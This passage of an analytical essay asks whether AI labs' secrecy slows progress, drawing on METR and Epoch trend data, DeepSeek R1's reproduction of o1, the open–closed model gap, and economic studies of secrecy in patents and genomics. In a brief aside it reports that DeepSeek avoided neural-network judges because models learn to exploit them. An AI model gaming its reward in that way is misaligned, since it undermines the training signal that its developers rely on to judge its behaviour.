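The newest values are even less certain. The enlarged set has 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

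Horizons on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 4 hours on METR's tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. On real research work, models reached that rate only for tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have if it had followed METR's extrapolated trend.

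### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tests of AI models stop being useful within one to three years because the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests so that researchers can compare models from different years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a similar index for mathematics, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

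P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all of these together, so a new model's score can be compared with an old one's even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scores 150.

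Epoch AI normally leaves out models released before 2023, so its capabilities index starts with GPT-4 and has no earlier period for comparison. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* extends the index back to December 2021 and fits two straight lines to the 17 models that set a record when they came out. In the best fit, the index rises by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 1.9 times as fast. The 90 per cent interval for that ratio is 1.3 to 3.1, and the change could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024.

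The first of these lines hides an uneven period. Dividing the same records at GPT-4 as well as at April 2024 gives three phases:

| Phase | Record at start | Record at end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | GLaM, 109.0 | GPT-4, 125.8 | 13 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4, 125.8 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.3 | 1.4 |
| April 2024 to November 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | 17 |

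The index rose quickly, almost stopped rising for a year after OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details, and then rose quickly again. The time horizon on METR's old tasks also grew little, from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 6.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo 13 months later. Someone arguing that secrecy slowed progress would probably cite that year, when other companies had to work out for themselves how to match GPT-4.

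Other factors explain most of the pause better than secrecy does. OpenAI knew how it had built GPT-4, yet it didn't release anything much better in 2023 either. GPT-4 had also used far more compute than earlier models, and its successors were slow to make a similar jump. If secrecy had been the main cause, progress should not have recovered in 2024, when the labs were at least as secretive.

The first phase also mixes open and secret research. Almost all of its gain came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI barely documented, although both relied on published work. The scores from this period are imprecise. Epoch's interval for GLaM, a Google model, runs from 89 to 116. Starting the phase with DeepMind's Gopher, released five days before GLaM, would raise its rate from 13 to 17 points a year, the same as in the last phase.

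Even an exact index would not establish how much faster progress became. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. On the ECI, "twice as fast" means gaining twice as many points a year, and a different statistical model could space those points differently.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

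Capability scores reflect both compute and methods. Publishing affects methods more directly, so a slowdown might be easier to see in algorithmic progress alone. Ho and colleagues estimate a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, or about 3-fold a year. For late 2022 to early 2025, Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain in their main sample, or about 3.3-fold a year if the first and last of their three periods are 20 months apart. On these figures, methods improved about as fast after the labs stopped publishing details as before.

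But the recent rate depends on which models are in the sample. The same conversion gives 1.6-fold a year for the ten major developers' models and about 10-fold for the larger half of those models. Ho has since accepted that the older estimate could be up to nine times too high. The uncertainty in both periods is much larger than any plausible effect of secrecy.

The estimates also measure different things. Some researchers measure how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance a year later. This tends to give high figures, because developers who are catching up can train on better data, copy known designs and learn from stronger models. Others measure how much the best models improved beyond what their extra compute would explain, which usually gives lower figures. Comparing an old estimate of the second kind with a new one of the first could suggest that progress sped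 up when it didn't. Reasoning models add another difficulty, because most studies leave out the compute these models use while answering.

The public contest to train a small GPT-2 model quickly shows how much the rate of progress can vary even when openness stays the same. By January 2025, about eight months after the contest began, contestants had made training 15 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a total speedup of 33 times after 82 improvements, the last of them in 2026. The next factor of 2.2 therefore took more than a year. Contestants shared their code throughout, so progress probably slowed because they ran out of easy improvements.

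### Other causes of the acceleration

Faster progress does not show that secrecy is harmless, because something else may have sped research up by more than secrecy slowed it down. Suppose secrecy had no effect in the earlier period and now has a cost of c, while everything else that changed multiplied the rate of progress by x. Then

observed change = (1 − c) × x

The rate of progress on the ECI rose by a factor of about 1.85. If secrecy did not slow progress, the other changes account for the whole increase. If secrecy cut the rate by 20 per cent, the other changes must have multiplied it by 2.3, and if secrecy cut it by 50 per cent, they must have multiplied it by 3.7. The trend is compatible with any of these, so estimating the effect of secrecy requires knowing how much the other changes contributed.

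Reasoning models, which labs began releasing in September 2024, are probably the largest of these changes. In a 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. For three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's horizon, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. More recently, Epoch AI put the rise at 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 for the rest. That ratio equals the 2.3 that a 20 per cent loss from secrecy would require, but it is poor evidence of such a loss. Labs have moved much of their effort to reasoning models, so the others may be improving slowly because fewer people work on them.

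Compute has grown quickly throughout, but steady growth alone would not make the trend accelerate. Compute for reinforcement learning, however, grew from a very small base, so it could rise unusually fast for a few years. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending. The labs' budgets have also grown at an increasing rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the recent acceleration to spending and other inputs.

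AI systems have also begun to speed up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. If the figure is right, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without the use of AI. METR also warned that its measure favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

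Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, some of Anthropic's rivals are progressing more slowly than they would with the full report. The public trends would not show this difference, because they include only the progress the rivals actually made.

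The harm from secrecy could also take years to appear. Eight of the eleven ideas that DeepSeek borrowed for V4 were public by 2021. Labs that stopped sharing in 2023 could still use ideas from many earlier papers, and would feel the loss only as those ideas ran out. If so, the trend up to 2025 would understate the eventual harm.

### How large a cost the trends could reveal

If secrecy slows progress by 20 per cent, an open field would progress 25 per cent faster (1/0.8 = 1.25). METR's doubling time since 2023 would then fall from 131 days to about 105 (131 × 0.8). METR's interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days, so the effect is about as large as the measurement error. Replacing some of the tasks shortened the estimate by a similar amount, from 165 days to 131.

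In practice, the problem is worse because nobody can measure the open field directly. Researchers have to compare the secretive period with an earlier one, which has errors of its own. Imagine that METR had measured an earlier period just as precisely, and that nothing had changed between the two except secrecy. If METR's range is a 95 per cent interval, the standard error of the logarithm of the doubling time is

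ln(161 / 107) / 3.92 ≈ 0.10

The difference between two such estimates has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 0.15. For a study to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.41. An open field would then have to progress about 1.5 times (e^0.41) as fast as a secretive one, which means that secrecy slows progress by 34 per cent. A study of this kind would usually miss a smaller slowdown.

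The before-and-after comparison is weak because it includes only three models from before 2023, and several large changes besides secrecy have happened since then. A 20 per cent slowdown in progress from secrecy would matter a great deal, but the trend data could not distinguish it from no slowdown.

### Better comparisons

A study could do better by comparing a part of AI research that became secretive with one that stayed open. If both would otherwise have sped up by the same factor, an estimate of the cost is

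c = 1 − (change in the closed field's rate) / (change in the open field's rate)

If the closed field became 1.6 times as fast while the open one became twice as fast, the loss of speed from secrecy would be 1 − 1.6/2, or 20 per cent. Compute, spending and AI assistance would not affect this figure if they had helped both fields equally.

That condition is hard to meet. The fourth measure in Epoch's 2026 report, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. In WeirdML, a model has no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch suggests that labs have not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. If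 the more secretive field also had problems that were easier to check automatically, this kind of comparison could make secrecy look beneficial.

Researchers could instead compare labs that closed at different dates, or closed labs with those that still publish. Epoch's table allows a rough comparison, with open weights as an imperfect sign that a lab is open about its methods. The table below gives the best score in each group.

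| Date | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 2024 | 127.7 | 132.3 | 4.6 |
| Late July 2025 | 145.3 | 148.8 | 3.5 |
| December 2025 | 145.3 | 154.0 | 8.7 |

In the year to July 2025, open-weight models gained slightly more than closed ones. By December 2025, however, they were further behind than they had been in July 2024. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so neither change is good evidence about the effect of secrecy. The closed labs also had more money and compute, which may explain some of their lead.

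Even with precise scores, a comparison between labs would measure how much secrecy sets back the secretive lab itself, and could miss a large slowdown across the field. When OpenAI withholds a method, DeepSeek loses access to it, while OpenAI can still read DeepSeek's papers. As in the earlier example with five labs, the secretive lab would come out ahead even though its secrecy had slowed the whole field.

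An experiment would avoid most of these problems. Organisers could set up many contests like the one with GPT-2 and randomly assign groups of teams to share their code or keep it secret. METR estimates that people in that contest put in about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. A group of five secretive teams, each aiming for a 20 per cent gain, would need about 1,600 hours of work and cost $250,000, which is little compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The contestants METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so sharing failures as well as code might save teams a lot of work. The results would apply most directly to small models, where an experiment takes minutes and a team can easily rediscover what its rivals have hidden.

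## How quickly rivals reproduce withheld results

Secrecy does little harm to rival labs if they soon discover the same thing themselves. The *replication lag* is the time between one lab first showing a result and another lab independently reproducing it. GPT-3 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, are two well-documented cases.

### GPT-3 and its successors

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises Ben Cottier's 2022 case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, which trace how GPT-3's capabilities spread to other developers. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. It scored about 2 per cent lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests.

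Neither figure shows how long rivals need when a lab withholds its method, because OpenAI had published most of GPT-3's. The figures also depend on the starting date. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier guesses that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper appeared. By that estimate, DeepMind finished training Gopher 14 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-3, and then kept it private for another year.

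Cottier thinks that a shortage of compute, and then of engineering expertise, slowed other developers most. DeepMind and Google already had both, but before GPT-3 they did not know that models like it would be so useful, or that making them larger would improve them so predictably. OpenAI therefore revealed more to its strongest rivals by showing the result than by explaining the details.

To judge how much sooner this made them act, Cottier first estimated when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3. He used three methods:

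- The average growth in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the real date. He gave this a weight of 30 per cent, since leading models use more compute than average.
- Allowing for models that use ten times the average pointed to July 2020, 2 months after the real date. This had a weight of 50 per cent.
- A researcher who had trained large models told him that GPT-3 had pushed other labs forward by about a year. This had a weight of 20 per cent.

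The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. Cottier gives a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 17 months but admits that it should probably be wider. The three methods' estimates alone range from 2 to 25 months.

Cottier's best guess for the effect on DeepMind and Google was shorter: six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind had told him that its researchers were already building larger models, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier could not tell whether the push came from the paper, from inside knowledge or from the publicity that followed. He also guessed that without the papers, another developer would have taken six months to match GPT-3 or to discover the scaling laws behind it, the formulas that predict how models improve with size and training. This is his closest estimate of how long rivals would take to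 replicate a secret result.

The smaller effects in the table are also Cottier's guesses. EleutherAI was a volunteer collective that tried to copy GPT-3 and got as far as a model with 20 billion parameters.

| What OpenAI published or withheld | Developer affected | Estimated effect | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings, published | EleutherAI | 1 month saved | 0–3 months |
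| Training code, withheld | EleutherAI | 2 months lost | 1–6 months |
| Training code, withheld | Meta | 2 weeks lost | 1–6 weeks |
| Training data and the code to prepare it, withheld | EleutherAI | 4 weeks lost | 1–10 weeks |

OpenAI's secrecy hurt Meta less than it hurt EleutherAI, because Meta had more engineers and most of EleutherAI's contributors worked part-time. But Nvidia's researchers still spent time duplicating work that OpenAI had kept private, by extending their free training software, Megatron-LM. Meta, AI21 Labs and EleutherAI all used it, so the duplicated work was at least public.

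Cottier also judged that releasing a model's weights had done little to speed up the development of better models. Open-weight models about as good as GPT-3 appeared two years after it, when Google and DeepMind already had better ones. He thought an earlier release would have changed little, because training a more advanced model takes compute and engineering skill, which an existing model's weights don't provide. The weights do help people who adapt a model to particular tasks. He guessed that OPT-175B and BLOOM, a similar open model, would bring that work forward by half a month.

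This was a reasonable view in 2022, when labs improved their models mainly by training bigger ones. It is less convincing now, because a researcher who starts from open weights can try new kinds of reinforcement learning without paying for the initial training. Cottier based his estimates on about 500 hours of research and conversations with about 30 experts, and says that many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

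### What o1 revealed

OpenAI withheld much more about o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 12 September 2024) explained that the company had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write out its reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before answering. It didn't describe the algorithm, how OpenAI had scored the model's attempts or which problems the model had practised on. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary instead, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

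Even so, rivals learned a good deal from the announcement. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Rivals now knew that the approach worked, especially for mathematics, and that spending more on it would bring further gains. OpenAI also called the training "highly data-efficient", so a lab did not need to collect an enormous set of problems before trying it.

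*o1 a technical primer* credits the computer scientist Sasha Rush with pointing out how much outsiders could reconstruct from the announcement's wording. The primer concludes that o1 has no separate program for searching through possible solutions and has instead learned to search within its chain of thought, though it acknowledges that outsiders did not know exactly how o1 worked. A lab that accepted this conclusion could still have skipped months of work on elaborate search methods.

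### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI announced two reasoning models, o1 and o1-preview, in September 2024, but at first released only the weaker one, o1-preview. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, four months later, in January 2025. It published the weights and described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The table compares the scores each company reported for its models.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
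|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |

R1 beat the September scores in mathematics and programming contests but fell short in science. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of WeirdML results, also found that R1 had not fully caught up. For comparison, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on the same problems.

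DeepSeek began with an ordinary text predictor, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded answers that matched a known solution or, for code, passed test cases, and gave a further reward for laying out the reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek did not use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges.

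GRPO, which V4 also uses, then favoured the answers that beat their group's average. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For each answer, the main term that training tries to increase is

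min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Here A is the advantage, and r is the probability of this answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function removes the incentive to push r past a limit set by ε, so one lucky batch of answers can't change the model too much. A second term penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

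Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained a model on a few thousand readable examples, made by rewriting R1-Zero's reasoning. It then ran two rounds of reinforcement learning, with a round of ordinary training on selected answers between them. It added a reward for keeping to one language and, near the end, rewards for being helpful and harmless.

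Much of what DeepSeek used came from earlier public work. The clipping rule came from OpenAI's proximal policy optimisation, so DeepSeek matched o1 partly with OpenAI's own published research. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out their steps. DeepSeek also used vLLM, a free program for running language models, and thousands of problems from public programming contests. It was already applying reinforcement learning to mathematics when it published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it might have arrived at R1 without any hint from OpenAI.

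Other researchers took up the method quickly. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that R1 might have inspired almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, said that researchers were using the method to improve existing models and extending it beyond mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had also used R1 to train several smaller models, which it released. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) then published a peer-reviewed version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. One of the reviewers, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". OpenAI had kept a working method from the field for only about four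 months, though nobody outside the company knows how closely DeepSeek's method resembles its own.

### Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models

R1 is good evidence of a short replication lag only if DeepSeek reproduced the result independently. In January 2025, the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of *distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs. A follower that distils gets some of the benefit of a secret method without discovering it.

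DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges, however, that the base model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, because some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by them. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such material in the last phase of the base model's training.

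Outsiders can't verify DeepSeek's denial because the company has not published its training data. Sun called the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication", and Scientific American reports Tunstall's view that other labs' replications show the recipe probably works well enough without copied examples, though this doesn't prove that DeepSeek used none. OpenAI had also hidden o1's raw reasoning, the part DeepSeek most needed, which would have made it hard to copy. On balance, R1 looks like a largely independent reproduction of o1's results, built on a base model that may have picked up some of OpenAI's earlier work from the web.

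The suspicion has since spread to other companies. *'DeepSeek' directory*, a list of links on the writer Gwern's website, includes a 2026 post in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million conversations with its models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the accusation, and the number of conversations doesn't show how much they improved anyone's model. If the accusation is right, some rivals have learned from Anthropic's models on a large scale without access to its methods.

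### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Some people use the gap between open-weight and closed models to estimate how fast rivals catch up. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. An Epoch AI page with earlier data put the average at three months and 7 points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the lag at 3.4 months for Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, using another index that combines many tests.

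The gap is wider on some specialised tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at 4 to 7 months on its tests of how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives more recent figures of about 7 months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, in September 2026, and 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities, in October. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for so easily.

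The gap between open and closed models looks smaller in months than in points. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a gap of 8 points would take seven months to close, yet the lag is only four months. This is likely because closed models improve in jumps. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already scored 60. The lag in months shows how long ago a closed model reached 51, but it can't show when an open one will reach 60.

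More importantly, none of these figures measures replication lag. An open-weight developer may know exactly how a closed lab got a result and still need months to find enough chips, so the gap can be longer than the time needed to rediscover the method. Distillation and leaks of know-how, for example when researchers change employers, shorten the gap. At least two people at leading labs agreed with Cottier that information about unreleased models sometimes reaches their peers elsewhere. One journalist seems to have described DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, 11 months before the company announced it.

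Release dates distort the comparison further. If a closed lab uses a model internally for six months before selling it, an open-weight model that matches it four months after its release is ten months behind. The gap also doesn't measure how quickly closed labs reproduce one another's results, which matters most for frontier research. Google may need a few weeks to reproduce an OpenAI result that takes a smaller company a year, or Google and OpenAI may each have secrets that the other never discovers.

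Distillation may also close the gap on some tasks more than others. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on software exploits, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model that has learned from another model's answers could do well on common kinds of question without having the underlying skill.

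### What a short lag costs

If rivals catch up in about four months, the lead from a secret may be worth a lot in a market where customers switch to the best model, but it is a small part of what the owner would gain if nobody else ever found the idea. Because the lag is short, the losses in the earlier model of five secretive labs, where some ideas never reached the other labs, are probably too high for results as visible as o1.

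Short lags can still add up when each advance builds on the one before. Suppose an open field makes a major advance every T months, and every lab has the same chance of making the next one. Under secrecy, a lab that did not make the last advance must spend L months reproducing it first. If q is the chance that the next advance falls to a different lab, the average step takes T + qL months, and the cost of secrecy is

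c = qL / (T + qL)

With five labs, q is 0.8. If advances come every 12 months (T) and the lag is 4 months (L), secrecy slows the field by 21 per cent. With a lag of only 1 month, the slowdown is 6 per cent. With a lag of 4 months and advances every 6 months, it is 35 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the formula probably exaggerates the slowdown, because the lab with the secret can carry on without waiting and the others can work on something else.

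The formula also ignores the work that goes into reproducing a result. A lab may catch up quickly only because it put many people and chips on the problem. If four rivals each assign 50 researchers to a withheld result for four months, together they use about 67 person-years on something a paper could have explained. The computing cost was small for R1. DeepSeek's final training on top of its base model cost the equivalent of $294,000, presumably not counting staff and failed experiments, while the base model had cost about $6 million. Once DeepSeek had published the recipe, other labs could start from it instead of repeating the search.

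OpenAI announced both GPT-3 and o1, so rivals knew what to look for. A lab that uses a new method only in an internal model gives no such signal, and its rivals might take much longer to find the method or never try. Rivals would also miss the many small improvements that a finished product doesn't reveal, and nobody has measured how long those take to replicate.

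## Experiments and natural experiments on secrecy in other fields

The frontier labs all became more secretive within a few years, so no similar group of labs stayed open to show how their research would otherwise have gone. Economists studying other fields have found better comparisons. One study is a controlled experiment, and the others use natural experiments, in which a war, a law or a coincidence made some knowledge secret or public while similar knowledge stayed as it was.

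### A programming contest

For *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests, to work for two weeks on a problem from Harvard Medical School. Contestants had to write a program that identified which gene segments made up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. A computer scored every submission for accuracy and speed.

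The researchers randomly formed three groups of about 244 people with similar skill ratings. In the closed group, contestants could see one another's scores but not their code. In the open group, everyone could read each submission's code as soon as it arrived. The mixed group worked in secret for a week and then shared everything. The closed and open groups had the same total prize money, but in the open group half of it went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

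| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group's best program scored 41 per cent higher than the closed group's, though the open group made fewer than a third as many submissions. Of the 33 people in the open group who submitted a program, 30 had read other people's code, looking at an average of 34 submissions each. The better contestants in the open group nearly caught up with its leader, but the group's median score was no higher than the closed group's.

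Sharing also seems to have discouraged people. Fewer took part, and those who did reported working 10.0 hours instead of 14.1, although only 60 per cent answered the survey about hours. According to the totals in the table, they made 3 submissions each instead of nearly 7. (The paper also gives 3.9 for the open group, which does not match those totals.) They also tried fewer approaches and concentrated on ones that had already scored well.

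The experiment's main weakness is that each arrangement ran only once. Contestants in the open group learned from one another, so one excellent early program could have raised many later scores, and a second run might not have produced such a program. The mixed group came between the other two on participation, variety and best score, which makes a fluke less likely. The difference in participation is also uncertain, because with groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. Boudreau and Lakhani report that the difference is clearer after allowing for skill. They warn that sharing will not always improve results, but expect the trade-off between reuse and effort to apply more widely.

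The closed group was in much the same position as the frontier labs, which can see how well a rival's model scores but not how the rival built it.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret and withhold the patent until the order was lifted. It issued over 11,000 such orders, about one for every 25 applications, on inventions such as radar and synthetic materials. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the remaining orders. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this common end date to study how secrecy affected later research. Compared with patents on similar inventions, an order delayed the patent on an invention from 1940 by about two and a half years, but had almost no effect on the timing of a patent on one from 1945.

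Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, so later patents cited the secret ones more than the others. To allow for this, Gross compared secret patents with public ones from the same year and technology class, and checked whether the difference changed with the length of secrecy. Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable public ones ever to be cited, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those from 1940. The loss appeared in patents filed three or four years later and then faded, which Gross interprets as a missing generation of follow-on inventions.

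Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on citations to the patents of firms with wartime research contracts. These firms could ask permission to share a secret invention with people the government trusted, especially military suppliers, so their ideas may have spread without publication.

Secrecy orders also reduced later patenting by the firms that received them. Gross compared firms with at least one order by the share of their wartime applications that became secret. Raising that share from zero to 100 percent lowered a firm's chance of patenting in the same technology between 1946 and 1950 by 27 percentage points, with a standard error of 9. The effect was nearly as large in the late 1950s. The firms may have done less research or just applied for fewer patents. Gross thinks less research is more likely, because the effect was stronger in small firms, and large firms would have been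 the ones to change how they protected their inventions.

A secrecy order could stop a firm from selling its invention as well as from describing it. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference. An AI lab can still sell a model made with a secret method, so these losses to the owner are a poor guide to how much a lab loses through secrecy.

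### Patents that became public sooner

Until 2000, the US Patent Office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. A law passed in 1999 required the office to publish most new applications 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

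Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested this with 316,563 US patent applications whose owners had also applied in Europe for the same invention. The European office already published applications after 18 months, so the new law changed the timing of only the American version. It changed by about two years according to the working paper, and about a year and a half according to the published version. Comparing the two versions before and after the law controls for differences in the quality of the inventions.

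Earlier publication increased the citations an American patent received over the next ten years by 14.7 per cent and cut the time to its first few citations by 25 to 29 per cent. Citations from the owner's later patents did not rise significantly, as one would expect if outsiders were learning something new. Very similar patents also became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors were repeating less of one another's work. The true effect may be larger, because some American inventors had probably already read the European versions.

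The law does not seem to have discouraged research. Firms in technologies where patents had been slow to appear gained the most from faster publication. A firm increased its research spending by about 4 per cent for every extra 16 months by which publication sped up. This figure combines the effect of revealing its own inventions with the benefit of seeing others'. Biomedical firms also licensed their inventions about 10 months sooner after the law took effect, according to *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*.

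The law still protected patent owners after they published. They could stop others from copying a patented invention, and could later claim royalties for its use between publication and the grant of the patent. A lab that publishes a training method without patenting it has no such protection, so this study is weak evidence that openness would leave a lab's incentives intact.

Patents normally combine disclosure with a monopoly, which makes it hard to study either alone, as a Cato Institute brief on the research explains. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) isolates disclosure by studying access to patents that were already public. Between 1975 and 1997, the Patent Office expanded a network of libraries where people could read patents. Until then, most inventors had to travel to Washington to read them. A new library changed who could easily read the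 patents without changing the legal rights attached to them.

After a library opened, local patenting rose by 8 to 20 per cent compared with similar regions. Inventors used more ideas from outside their region, and the effect was greatest in technologies with more informative patents. According to an earlier version of the study, the benefit disappeared once people could read patents online.

### Genes, mice and scientific boycotts

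Around 2000, a public project and a private company, Celera, were both sequencing the human genome. The public project released its data within 24 hours. Celera held intellectual property rights for up to two years over the genes it had sequenced first, until the public project sequenced them again. According to NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation*, a summary of the research, the two efforts used different methods, so each sequenced some genes before the other.

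Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the two sets of genes and found that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the estimation method. The gap persisted after the genes became public, so rediscovery did not immediately remove the effect. The estimate would be too high if Celera reached the less promising genes first. It also concerns legal restrictions, which can deter people who know the data exist, whereas an AI lab's secrecy works mainly by keeping people from knowing.

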